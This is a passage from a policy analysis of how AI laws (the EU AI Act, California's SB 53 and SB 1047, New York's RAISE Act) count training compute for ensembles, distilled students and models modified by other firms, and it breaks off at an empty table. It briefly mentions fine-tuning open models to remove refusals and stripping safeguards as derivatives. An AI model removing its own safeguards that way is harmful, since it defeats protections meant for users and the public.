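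The Forum also counts a chat model and its separate safety filter as two models. Adding their compute would rarely matter, because the filter is normally much smaller and doesn't make the answers any more capable. The Forum would count one model, however, if the developer trained the two together by setting them against each other, so that the filter learned from the chat model's attempts to get past it and the chat model learned from being blocked. Erben and colleagues would also count both networks when each depends on the other during training.

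Casper and colleagues' exemption for work done purely to reduce risks could cover training like this. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. For a small filter, the disagreement affects only a tiny part of the total compute.

### The line between a model and a system

The EU's compute threshold applies to models, which the AI Act tries to keep distinct from systems. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems by themselves. They become systems when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and is a system because it usually has some form of interface.

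Under the recital, a chat window, a search tool and a filter belong to the system, so a provider doesn't have to add their compute to the model's total. But a system can contain more than one model, and the recital doesn't explain how to count them. For example, FlexOlmo with a chat window is a system whether its eight experts are one model or several.

Companies also have reasons to draw the line between model and system where it suits them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from up to three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights, Clearview answered that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper attributes those outcomes mainly to differences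 in privacy law, so the case is better evidence that companies will make this argument than that it works.

The California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) took another approach, which avoided having to draw the line precisely. A model above the threshold was a "covered model", and many of the developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". Elsewhere the bill used the phrase "other software, including other models", so an ensemble or a routed service containing one covered model would very likely have been a derivative.

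One part over 10^26 was enough to bring a combined system under the bill, so nobody would have had to add up the compute of the parts. Harm from a combination didn't count against the covered model if that model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it. The bill left a gap for systems made only of models below the threshold, which contained no covered model and so could not be derivatives of one.

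### Five models behind one router

Suppose a company pre-trains five models separately, one each for programming, biology, mathematics, law and general conversation, and sells them as a single chat service with a router. Each model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, which is below 10^26, but the five together took 2 × 10^26.

| Approach | What it counts | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Five models with 4 × 10^25 each | No |
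| Erben and colleagues | Five models with 4 × 10^25 each | No |
| EU, model kept apart from system | Five models with 4 × 10^25 each | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Five models with 4 × 10^25 each, none covered | No |
| Casper and colleagues | One system with 2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, after a short joint run | One model with just over 2 × 10^26 | Yes |

In the EU, the answer matters mainly for paperwork, because each model is already well over 10^25 FLOP. The company would have five models with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission of each. If the figures were ten times smaller, the answer would determine whether the EU threshold is crossed, because each model would be below it at 4 × 10^24 FLOP but their sum of 2 × 10^25 would be above it.

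Under California's SB 53, the five models would probably count as separate models. The law's broad definition of an AI model gives some support for treating the whole service as one model, but its sentence on compute describes one original run and later modifications, which does not fit five unrelated runs well.

The sum also depends on whether the models share a base. If the company had pre-trained one base model with 3 × 10^25 and used another 1 × 10^25 to turn it into each specialist, each specialist would still have taken 4 × 10^25 to train. Counting the base once, the whole service would have used only 8 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold even if a regulator adds up the compute for all the models.

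### Whether to add up an ensemble's compute

The main reason to add up the models' compute is that a combination can do better than any of its parts. Li and colleagues found this when they compared ensembles with single models that had used the same amount of compute. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. An ensemble of eight experts with 1.3 billion parameters each averaged 14.6, compared with 16.3 for a single 1.3-billion-parameter model. In a larger test, an ensemble of 64 small experts did about as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times as many GPU hours. If results like these held for frontier models, the total compute would be a reasonable guide to an ensemble's capability, or might even underestimate it.

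Voting can also improve accuracy. If five models each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. Regulators care about what people can do with a product, and its users get the majority's answer. A rule that never adds the models' compute together also gives developers a reason to build several models just below the threshold instead of one above it.

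Scaling laws relate a single model's error to the compute used to train it. They don't predict how well five trained models will perform behind a router, so five models trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in total won't necessarily have the abilities of one model trained with that much compute.

The experiments give mixed support for adding the members' training compute together. Li and colleagues found that ensembles did poorly when each member trained on a random share of the same text, so the benefit depended on the members having learned different things. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' tests with 7-billion-parameter models, an ensemble of specialists scored 43.4, and a single model that continued training on all the data scored 44.5. The comparison slightly favored the single model, which also had the data from the joint stage, but the ensemble showed no sign of the advantage Li and colleagues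 found with smaller models. Models that trained on similar text also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from voting.

Adding up the models' training compute would have some strange consequences. A small company that trains nothing and offers five other companies' models through one menu would be selling a system with 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Including a weak sixth model would raise the total without improving the service. Asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer can also improve results, but nobody would multiply the model's training compute by five.

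The case for adding up the training compute of the parts therefore depends on how closely they work together. When experts share a network, as in FlexOlmo, it makes sense to add their compute and count the base once, because all of that training shapes the answer. The case is less clear for an ensemble of specialists that blends its predictions at every token, and the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones thresholds are meant to cover. For a router that sends each question to one model, the compute of the largest model is a better guide, because the other models don't affect the answer.

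## Distillation: whether the teacher's compute belongs to the student

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can end up nearly as capable as the teacher while using far less compute of its own and inheriting no weights. A regulator can trace the inherited weights in a merged or enlarged model back to the training that produced them, but a distilled student may have none to trace. Regulators disagree about whether the teacher's training compute should count toward the student's total.

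### The three amounts of compute

There are two common ways to distill a model. In the older one, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in ordinary text, and the student is trained to reproduce those probabilities. The student learns more from each token this way than from the text alone. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the text shows only that "Canberra" came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" was a plausible mistake and "banana" was not. In the other method, the teacher generates new text, such as worked solutions to problems, and the student trains on it like any other text.

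Both methods use compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the outputs, and train the student. In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI pointed out that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn.

DistilBERT, which Hugging Face built in 2019 from Google's language model BERT, is an early example. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the compute ratio may not hold for frontier models.

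Developers of newer models rarely publish enough to calculate such a ratio. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training when they were released in April 2025. Microsoft released phi-4 in December 2024, after training it partly on synthetic data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Epoch AI, generating that data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4, not including the compute used to train GPT-4o. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case because phi-4 used an unusually large share of synthetic text. At that rate, a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the EU threshold once its provider counted the compute used to generate the synthetic data.

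In a hypothetical case, a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher with 2 trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 2.5 trillion tokens, which takes 1 × 10^25 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 250 billion parameters from random weights on 20 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Reading | What it counts | Student's total | Over 10^26? |
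|---|---|---|---|
| Last-run | The student's training | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Weight-lineage | The same, since the student inherited no weights | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Commission | The student's training and the generation of outputs | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| Full-lineage | Both of these and the teacher's training | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes |

All four totals are above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If every figure were ten times smaller, the result in the EU would also depend on the reading, because the student would be below the threshold on the Commission reading, at 4 × 10^24, and above it on the full-lineage reading, at 2.4 × 10^25.

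### What the Commission counts

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's final guidelines counts the compute used to train the student and to generate non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples. It does not count the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation".

The rule on discarded samples can greatly change the student's total. If the developer in the example had kept only one in ten of the teacher's tokens, the teacher would have generated 25 trillion tokens, using 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the student's total would have been 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

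The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer could therefore publish the teacher's 2.5 trillion tokens, train on them, and subtract 1 × 10^25 FLOP from the student's total. Few developers may want to do this, since it would let competitors use the data. Casper and colleagues would close this gap by counting a developer's own open releases from roughly the six months before work on the model began, but the guidelines have no such rule.

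Casper and colleagues describe the Commission's earlier draft as counting teacher models, but the AI Office's consultation text of April 2025 gives little support for this. That text counted activities "directly feeding into" training, giving synthetic data generation as the example, and its section on compute didn't mention distillation. It also excluded activities before the large pre-training run, and developers normally train a teacher before its student. The final guidelines therefore seem to have clarified the Commission's position more than reversed it.

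The draft allowed reasonable estimates when a provider generated data with another company's model, or bought the data, without knowing how much compute generating it took. The final guidelines omit this useful passage and rely on their general 30% margin of error.

That margin is hard to meet for someone else's model. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating compute from its market value. Suppose another company sold the 2.5 trillion tokens for $10 per million, or $25 million in total. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, $25 million would buy 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is two and a half times what the teacher used in the example. The buyer can't see how much of the price was profit.

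### Students that don't fit the rule neatly

The rule on synthetic data works best when the teacher writes text. When the student copies the teacher's probabilities, the teacher adds only those probabilities to ordinary text. To supply them, it would have to process all 20 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the student's own training. The exclusion covers training a parent model but not running it, and the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The compute for running the teacher should therefore probably count, which would bring the student's total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

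Codistillation, in which the student learns from the teacher while the teacher is still training, is harder to classify. Epoch AI notes that Meta used it for Llama 4 Maverick. The same teacher predictions can train both models. The compute used to make them is part of the teacher's training, so the provider can leave it out of the student's total, but it also produces the student's training data, so the provider should probably include it. The annex doesn't address this case.

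Some students also start with weights from their teachers. Hugging Face started DistilBERT from half of BERT's layers and then trained it to imitate the whole model. The compute that trained those layers counts under the Commission's rule on existing weights, but not under the exclusion for parent models. The rule on weights should probably take priority, since otherwise a provider could avoid it by adding a little distillation to any model it had built from older weights. If it does, and the developer in the example had started the student from some of the teacher's layers, the student's total could be 2.4 × 10^26 instead of 4 × 10^25, even if the two versions performed equally well.

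### One model or two

The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model, partly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to distinguish one model from the next. This approach can conflict with the exclusion for parent models.

In the version of the example with figures ten times smaller, one company trains both models. If the student counts as later work on the teacher, the two are one model, and the teacher's training is part of that model's own training. The total is then 2.4 × 10^25, and the exclusion has no effect. If the student's training starts a new lifecycle, the student is a separate model with a total of 4 × 10^24.

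A student trained from random weights on 20 trillion tokens is more naturally counted as a separate model from its teacher, because it has had a large pre-training run of its own. This is less obvious for a student pruned from its teacher and trained briefly. Either way, a provider shouldn't be able to avoid separate documentation by calling the student the same model as its teacher, while also excluding the teacher's compute by calling it a different one.

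The wording of the exclusion adds to the confusion, because it applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this would let a provider leave out a model's own pre-training compute if the model generated some of its own training data. The Commission can't have intended that, since it always counts compute that directly updates the model's weights. The phrase probably means only that a provider doesn't have to count the same training compute twice.

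### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed that year, used the teacher's compute to help decide whether a distilled model was covered, but did not add it to the student's total. The act defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost was above $5 million.

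The bill counted only the compute cost of the final training run, priced at average US cloud rates. At $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, $5 million would buy 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student in the example would have cost about $30 million to train, so it would have been a frontier model.

The clause covered only students that were smaller than the teacher and had "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it left out clearly weaker ones. The teacher itself had to be over 10^26 operations, which excluded a student of a student. The definition also required a "supervised learning technique", so a developer might have argued that reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge didn't count. But the bill set no minimum for how much of the teacher's output the student had to use.

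The law firm Burgher Gray objected in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the $5 million figure would catch well-funded startups. It thought a company with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation would have to write full safety protocols. But the bill's main duties applied only to a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. The startup would have been far below that amount. Even a company producing students at $30 million each would have needed four to exceed it.

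The clause therefore mainly affected companies that the bill already covered. They would have needed a safety protocol and test records for each qualifying student before deploying it, in addition to those for the teacher.

The 2026 amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the 2025 article. Cooley notes that the new definition of a frontier model has neither the distillation clause nor the cost test. The definition now follows California's, so the student in the example, at 3 × 10^25, would be well below the threshold. It would be hard for the state's Department of Financial Services to restore the distillation clause by rule after the legislature had removed it.

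### The case for counting the teacher

If training compute is a stand-in for capability, a count that leaves out the teacher's compute underestimates the student's capability. Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole" and say that accounting standards may be of little use unless they close it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted training budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of R1, a stronger reasoning model that helped train it. DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025 on V3's own base model, so V3's teacher was presumably an earlier version, and anyone adding up the full lineage would need to know which one.

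In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) applies the argument to SB 53. He worries that a developer could train a large teacher and distill it into a smaller model that has frontier capabilities but falls outside the law. To prevent this, he suggests that California's Department of Technology may need to count the teacher's compute when deciding whether a student is a frontier model. He concedes that this would make it less clear what counts as one model, and would be hard to do when nobody has published the teacher's compute. The department can only recommend this change, and the legislature would have to adopt it.

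Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, a model that a developer trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to produce a student below the threshold. They propose two remedies. One is to regulate every student whose teacher is over the threshold, which resembles New York's clause without the $5 million minimum. The other is to set a threshold about ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

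The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. Some of the examples measure how much smaller the student is, not how much compute it saves at equal performance. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT. In comparisons of distilled and ordinary models that perform equally well, the best distilled ones used 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. That factor would put the American threshold at 4 × 10^25 operations, and the student in the example, with 3 × 10^25 of its own training, would fall below it.

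### The case against

The Commission's concern about public data applies even more strongly to teachers. People post text written by chatbots on the web, and developers collect it with other web text, usually without being able to tell which model wrote it. Under a strict full-lineage rule, a model trained on such text would inherit the compute of every chatbot whose output was in it. Nobody could calculate that total, and it would be of very little use for assessing the model.

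A full-lineage count also doesn't depend on how much the student learned from the teacher. Suppose a developer uses 10 million tokens from the 2-trillion-parameter teacher to improve the style of a small chatbot. Generating them takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but the rule would add the teacher's entire 2 × 10^26, five million times as much.

A regulator could count the teacher's training compute in proportion to the share of the student's training text that the teacher wrote. In the main example, the teacher wrote an eighth of the text, so the student would inherit 2.5 × 10^25 and have a total of 6.5 × 10^25. But there is no good reason to think ability transfers in proportion to tokens, since a small set of excellent worked solutions may teach a student more than a much larger amount of ordinary text.

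If a teacher's compute counts toward each of its students, a teacher with five students has its compute counted six times. Some critics would also object to this double counting, but that objection is weaker, because a shared base model's compute already counts in full toward every model built on it. A single student's total should still include the same training only once, for example when the teacher and student share a base.

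The full sum can still overstate a student's capabilities. Suppose a teacher took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, generating its outputs took 5 × 10^23, and training the student took 3 × 10^24. The student's full-lineage total of 1.15 × 10^25 exceeds the EU threshold, even though the teacher's total does not and the student is probably no better than the teacher. For ordinary distillation, using the larger of the two models' totals would make more sense than using their sum. This rule would need exceptions for students that surpass their teachers, as can happen with kickstarting, a related method in which trained agents help a new one learn the same task.

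### Who trained the teacher

A developer that trains its own teacher above the threshold is often regulated already. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. Distilling its teacher therefore wouldn't exempt Curl's developer from the law. The developer would avoid only the transparency report for the student, because the student wouldn't be a frontier model.

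Duties under the EU's AI Act depend more on release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that uses a teacher only to train other models may therefore have no duties for that teacher, unless the Commission treats the teacher and student as one model.

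The table uses the original figures for California and figures ten times smaller for the EU, and assumes that the student is a separate model:

| The teacher | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Same company, released | Company covered; report due for the teacher but not the student | Systemic-risk duties for the teacher but not the student |
| Same company, never released | Company covered; no report due for either model | Probably no systemic-risk duties for either model |
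| Another company | Student's company not covered | No systemic-risk duties for the student |

The Commission could still designate the student as a model with systemic risk in any of the EU cases.

When another company owns the teacher, counting the teacher's compute can decide whether the student's developer is covered at all, but the developer is also least likely to know the figure. Casper and colleagues would count what a developer incurs through its own work, purchases and partnerships, so if the developer buys access to the teacher, they would seem to count the queries but not the teacher's training. Their total for the student would then be 4 × 10^25, the same as the Commission's. Curl doesn't distinguish between the developer's own teacher and someone else's, and Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy would cover the student in both cases.

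A rule that counted the compute of every outside teacher would also affect very small developers. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six trained on outputs from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Under such a rule, all of GPT-4's training compute would count toward Orca. New York's 2025 bill avoided this by also taking into account how much the student's developer had spent, so an outside team could make a frontier model by distillation without taking on a large developer's duties.

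## Models modified by another company

Companies often take a model that someone else has released and train it further. The total compute used to train the resulting model can then exceed a threshold that neither company exceeded alone. That total doesn't determine which company, if either, has to meet the threshold's requirements.

Suppose Alder, a fictional developer, trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. Birch, an unrelated company, downloads them, trains them on its own data with another 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells the resulting model. The total training compute is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over California's threshold of 10^26. Alder's training accounts for 80% of the threshold amount and Birch's for 30%.

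If Alder had done all the training, SB 53 would apply with little dispute. With two companies, every way of assigning the duties has a drawback. Birch could be responsible for the total, although it did only 27% of the training. Alder could be responsible for it, although it may not know that Birch exists. Or the law could count each company's compute separately, which would leave nobody responsible for a model whose combined compute is over the threshold.

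### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Most modifications don't make the modifier a provider.

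Birch used more than 2.7 × 10^25, a third of Alder's 8 × 10^25, so it becomes a provider. Alder's model is also far above 10^25, and the Commission presumes that a new provider's version of a systemic-risk model has high-impact capabilities too. Birch must therefore notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties. If it had used 2.5 × 10^25, it would have had no duties as a model provider, though it could still have been the provider of an AI system built around the model.

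The Commission made the test relative because the same change takes more compute on a bigger model. By the rule of thumb for dense transformers, if Alder trained P parameters on D tokens, it used about 6 × P × D operations. Training the same weights on d further tokens takes about 6 × P × d. The number of parameters cancels out, so the test is whether d is more than a third of D, whatever the model's size.

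That equivalence does not hold for reinforcement learning, because the compute a model uses to write its attempts should count only when the base model has systemic risk. Suppose a modifier uses 40% as much compute for reinforcement learning as the original training used, and 77% of that goes to writing attempts. If the base model has systemic risk, all of this compute counts and the modifier exceeds the threshold. If the base model does not have systemic risk, the compute that counts is only about 9% of the original training compute, far below the threshold.

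The Commission doesn't derive the figure of a third. It argues that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly, use enough data to matter for copyright, and change the systemic risk in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which Pistillo and Villalobos used for their 15% proposal, a third more compute would lower prediction error by about 4%, which is noticeable but hardly a natural boundary. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test at present and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

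Under the third reason, the original provider can't foresee the effects of large modifications, but it can presumably foresee the effects of some small ones. For example, someone will almost certainly fine-tune an open model to stop it refusing requests, so Alder's own risk assessment ought to cover that.

A modifier that becomes a provider needs technical documentation only for its modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the data it added. Birch therefore doesn't have to reconstruct what Alder did. These limits don't apply to the systemic-risk duties. That makes sense because the danger comes from the whole model, but it means Birch must assess a model when it saw only about the last quarter of the training. If Birch is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

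Many companies fine-tune a model through an online service and never receive a copy of it. The Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. If Birch had sent its data to Alder's service, Alder might have counted as the modifier. The work would then have been part of Alder's own lifecycle, which has no one-third limit.

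A company can become the provider of someone else's model without training it. Suppose Alder had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from its release, and Birch built the unmodified model into a product and sold that product there. The Commission would treat Birch as the model's provider.

### When the original figure is missing

Developers often don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a legal threshold in its place. The test is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other base model.

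| Base model | Test if the figure is known | Test if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 8 × 10^25 (Alder) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

If Alder kept its figure secret, the threshold for Birch would fall by a factor of eight. A company that used 1 × 10^25 to modify the same model would then be a provider with full systemic-risk duties, but it would have none of those duties if Alder published the figure. It is odd for a company's legal position to depend on another company's disclosure. The fallback does at least discourage modifiers from staying ignorant on purpose, since not knowing the figure nearly always makes the test stricter.

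The drop matters more for ordinary companies when the base model is below 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb, 3.3 × 10^22 operations is enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 55 billion tokens. A company with a large archive of technical documents could reach that without thinking of itself as a model developer.

The fallback applies only if the modifier cannot estimate the original model's compute. Birch can count the parameters in the weights it downloaded, so the figure it lacks is usually the number of training tokens. If Birch estimates Alder's compute at 8 × 10^25 and the Commission's 30% margin applies, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26. One third of that is between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^25. Birch's 3 × 10^25 is inside this range, so an acceptable estimate could put it above or below the one-third threshold.

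### Three modifiers in a row

The people who modify an open model can publish their versions too, and others can build on those. Suppose three unrelated companies modify Alder's model one after another, and each adds 25% to the compute of the version it downloaded:

| Model | Compute added | A third of the version downloaded | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's release | | | 8 × 10^25 |
| First modifier | 2 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
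| Second modifier | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| Third modifier | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.56 × 10^26 |

The total has almost doubled, although no modifier has exceeded its own threshold. A single company that added the same 7.6 × 10^25 would have used nearly three times the amount that makes it a provider. Eight successive modifiers, each adding just under a third, could bring the total to about ten times the original compute.

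The Commission's guidelines don't address chains of modifications, and "original model" could have more than one meaning. If it means the version that each company downloaded, nobody becomes a provider. If it means Alder's release, which is the last version that had a provider, the third modifier becomes one, because 3.1 × 10^25 is more than 2.7 × 10^25. A regulator could also add up all the compute used since Alder's release, in which case the second modifier already exceeds that threshold, at 4.5 × 10^25.

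Adding up all the modifications fits the reason for the rule best, because Alder couldn't foresee any of the changes between its model and the latest one. But it makes the second company a provider partly because of training that the first company did, and the second company may have no record of that training. Without records, the fallback could make all three companies providers, since each used far more than 3.3 × 10^24. Companies that might not be providers if they documented their compute carefully could therefore all become providers if they published nothing.

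Long chains at this scale are unlikely. At Pistillo and Villalobos's figure of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, the cheapest step in the table costs $20 million, and few companies would spend that and then give the weights away. At a tenth of the scale, the steps cost $2 million to $3 million. Chains at that smaller scale would also weaken the EU rule more, because Alder's release, at 8 × 10^24 operations, would have had no systemic-risk duties either. The last model in the chain, at 1.56 × 10^25, would be over the threshold, but no provider would be responsible for it.

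A single modification can take a model past 10^25 FLOP without meeting the one-third test. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the base model's compute. This can happen with any base model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate such a model if it became aware of it.

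### Testing behaviour instead of counting

The Commission uses compute only as a proxy for whether a model has changed significantly. Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes judging whether a modified model is new by changes in its behaviour.

This test can catch small, harmful changes that the one-third rule misses. Suppose Alder's model has a trillion parameters and somebody fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of examples in which the assistant complies with requests it would normally refuse. This takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the original compute, so the one-third rule doesn't cover it. But if the fine-tuning works, comparing the two models' answers to dangerous requests would immediately show the change. The test could also help a modifier that spent a lot of compute on something harmless, such as improving the model's Finnish.

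It is hard to decide how much change is enough, and on which tasks. Every successful fine-tune changes behaviour, since that is its purpose. Small changes are also hard to measure. If the original model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly and the modified one answers 73%, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, assuming the two models' mistakes are independent, so the improvement could be due to chance. Using more questions would help, as would comparing the models question by question.

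A company also can't apply a test of behaviour until it has trained the model. Birch can work out its planned compute before it starts, but with a test of behaviour it would learn that it was a provider only after spending the money. For a small company, thoroughly evaluating two models could cost more than the fine-tuning.

It would make more sense to use both compute and behaviour. Most modifiers can tell in advance from their compute that they have nothing to do, and the model's behaviour can be used to decide cases where there is reason to worry about a small modification. The Commission's guidelines allow for this in principle, since the question is whether the model has changed significantly, but they don't explain how to measure the change.

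### Whose computing counts in California

SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its threshold adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, so Birch's model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, is probably a frontier model. The duties depend on whether Birch is a frontier developer, which is a separate question.

Curl thinks the law could reach further than the legislature intended. Airbnb makes extensive use of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Curl argues that if Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Because its revenue exceeds $500 million, it would also have the heavier duties of a large frontier developer. The Qwen model would have to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, or close to it. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it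 used, so Airbnb might not be able to find out whether the law covered it.

The definition of a frontier developer weakens this argument considerably. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, defines one as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The obvious meaning is that the person's own computing has to exceed 10^26 operations, so Airbnb would have to use that much itself.

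| Case | Adding the original run | Counting only the person's own compute |
|---|---|---|
| Alder trains a model with 8 × 10^25 | Not a frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| Birch adds 3 × 10^25 to it | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| A retailer adds 10^22 to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| A company adds 1.2 × 10^26 to Alder's model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

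Some doubt remains, because the definition measures the person's computing against the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the instruction to add the original run. A defender of Curl's position could argue that the original run therefore counts toward Birch's amount, whoever carried it out. But then the words about what the person has used would have almost no effect, since anyone who modified a frontier model would automatically meet them.

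Other evidence favours counting only the person's own compute. The legislature asked the Department of Technology to review the definitions so that "frontier developer" would apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier", according to the section on the review, which Counsel Stack also reproduces. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes the companies with the fullest duties as ones that use an extraordinarily high amount of computing power. Neither description fits a travel company that fine-tunes a chatbot. A court might decide differently in Illinois, where the engrossed bill defined a frontier developer without California's words about intended compute.

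If that is the right reading, Birch's model is a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a transparency report for it. The same reading makes it unclear how to treat a group of companies. The definition of a large frontier developer includes the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), but the definition of a frontier developer refers only to the computing that a "person" has used. A group could have one subsidiary train the base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another continue training it with 3 × 10^25. A court would probably disregard an arrangement made to stay under the threshold, but the statute doesn't address it.

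Curl also warns that if modifiers don't inherit the original compute, companies that build applications, such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, could deploy models at or near the frontier with limited oversight. As a compromise, he proposes counting a model's whole compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He admits that this definition has its own ambiguities. A threshold set as a share of the original compute, as in the EU, would be easier to check. A threshold of one third, for example, would cover Birch but not a retailer that added 10^22 operations.

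The Department of Technology can only recommend such a change, though Curl writes as though it could make one. Counting a company's own compute would suit the department's aim of early and simple determinations, because a company knows its own plans and doesn't need Alibaba's records. The department must also consider how easily outsiders can check who is covered, and neither approach makes that easy.

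On its web page about the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions until 1 June 2026. The first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the entry for it in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. Other proposals seem unlikely to settle the matter. An expert panel's recommendations to the governor in the autumn, listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, include emergency shutdown powers and licensed auditors, but none would change who counts as a frontier developer.

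### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

The California Legislature's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with modified models much more explicitly. A company that crossed its fine-tuning line, 3 × 10^25 operations on a covered model at a cost above $10 million, was meant to become the developer of a new covered model, with a developer's duties. Below that line, the result could be a "covered model derivative", which the bill defined as any of the following:

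- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had changed after training in a way unrelated to fine-tuning, for example by removing safeguards or giving it access to tools
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million
- a copy combined with other software.

The original developer stayed partly responsible for derivatives. It had to take reasonable care to prevent them from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its safety protocol had to explain how it tested for the effects of later modifications. Its duties to protect models from theft and be able to shut them down covered only derivatives it controlled. This limit is realistic because a developer can't shut down a copy on a computer it doesn't control.

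The third kind of derivative left out fine-tunes that cost less than $10 million. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, $10 million buys 10^25, so a fine-tune that used between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative, but a cheaper one wasn't. The cheaper one didn't fit the second kind either, because that kind excluded fine-tuning. Read literally, the definition made the original developer responsible for an exact copy of its model and for an expensive fine-tune, but possibly not for a cheap one, even though cheap fine-tuning is the usual way to remove refusals. This looks like a drafting mistake.

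SB 1047's line was a fixed amount, so it compares with the EU's like this:

| Compute of the base | SB 1047: a new covered model from | EU: a new provider above |
|---|---|---|
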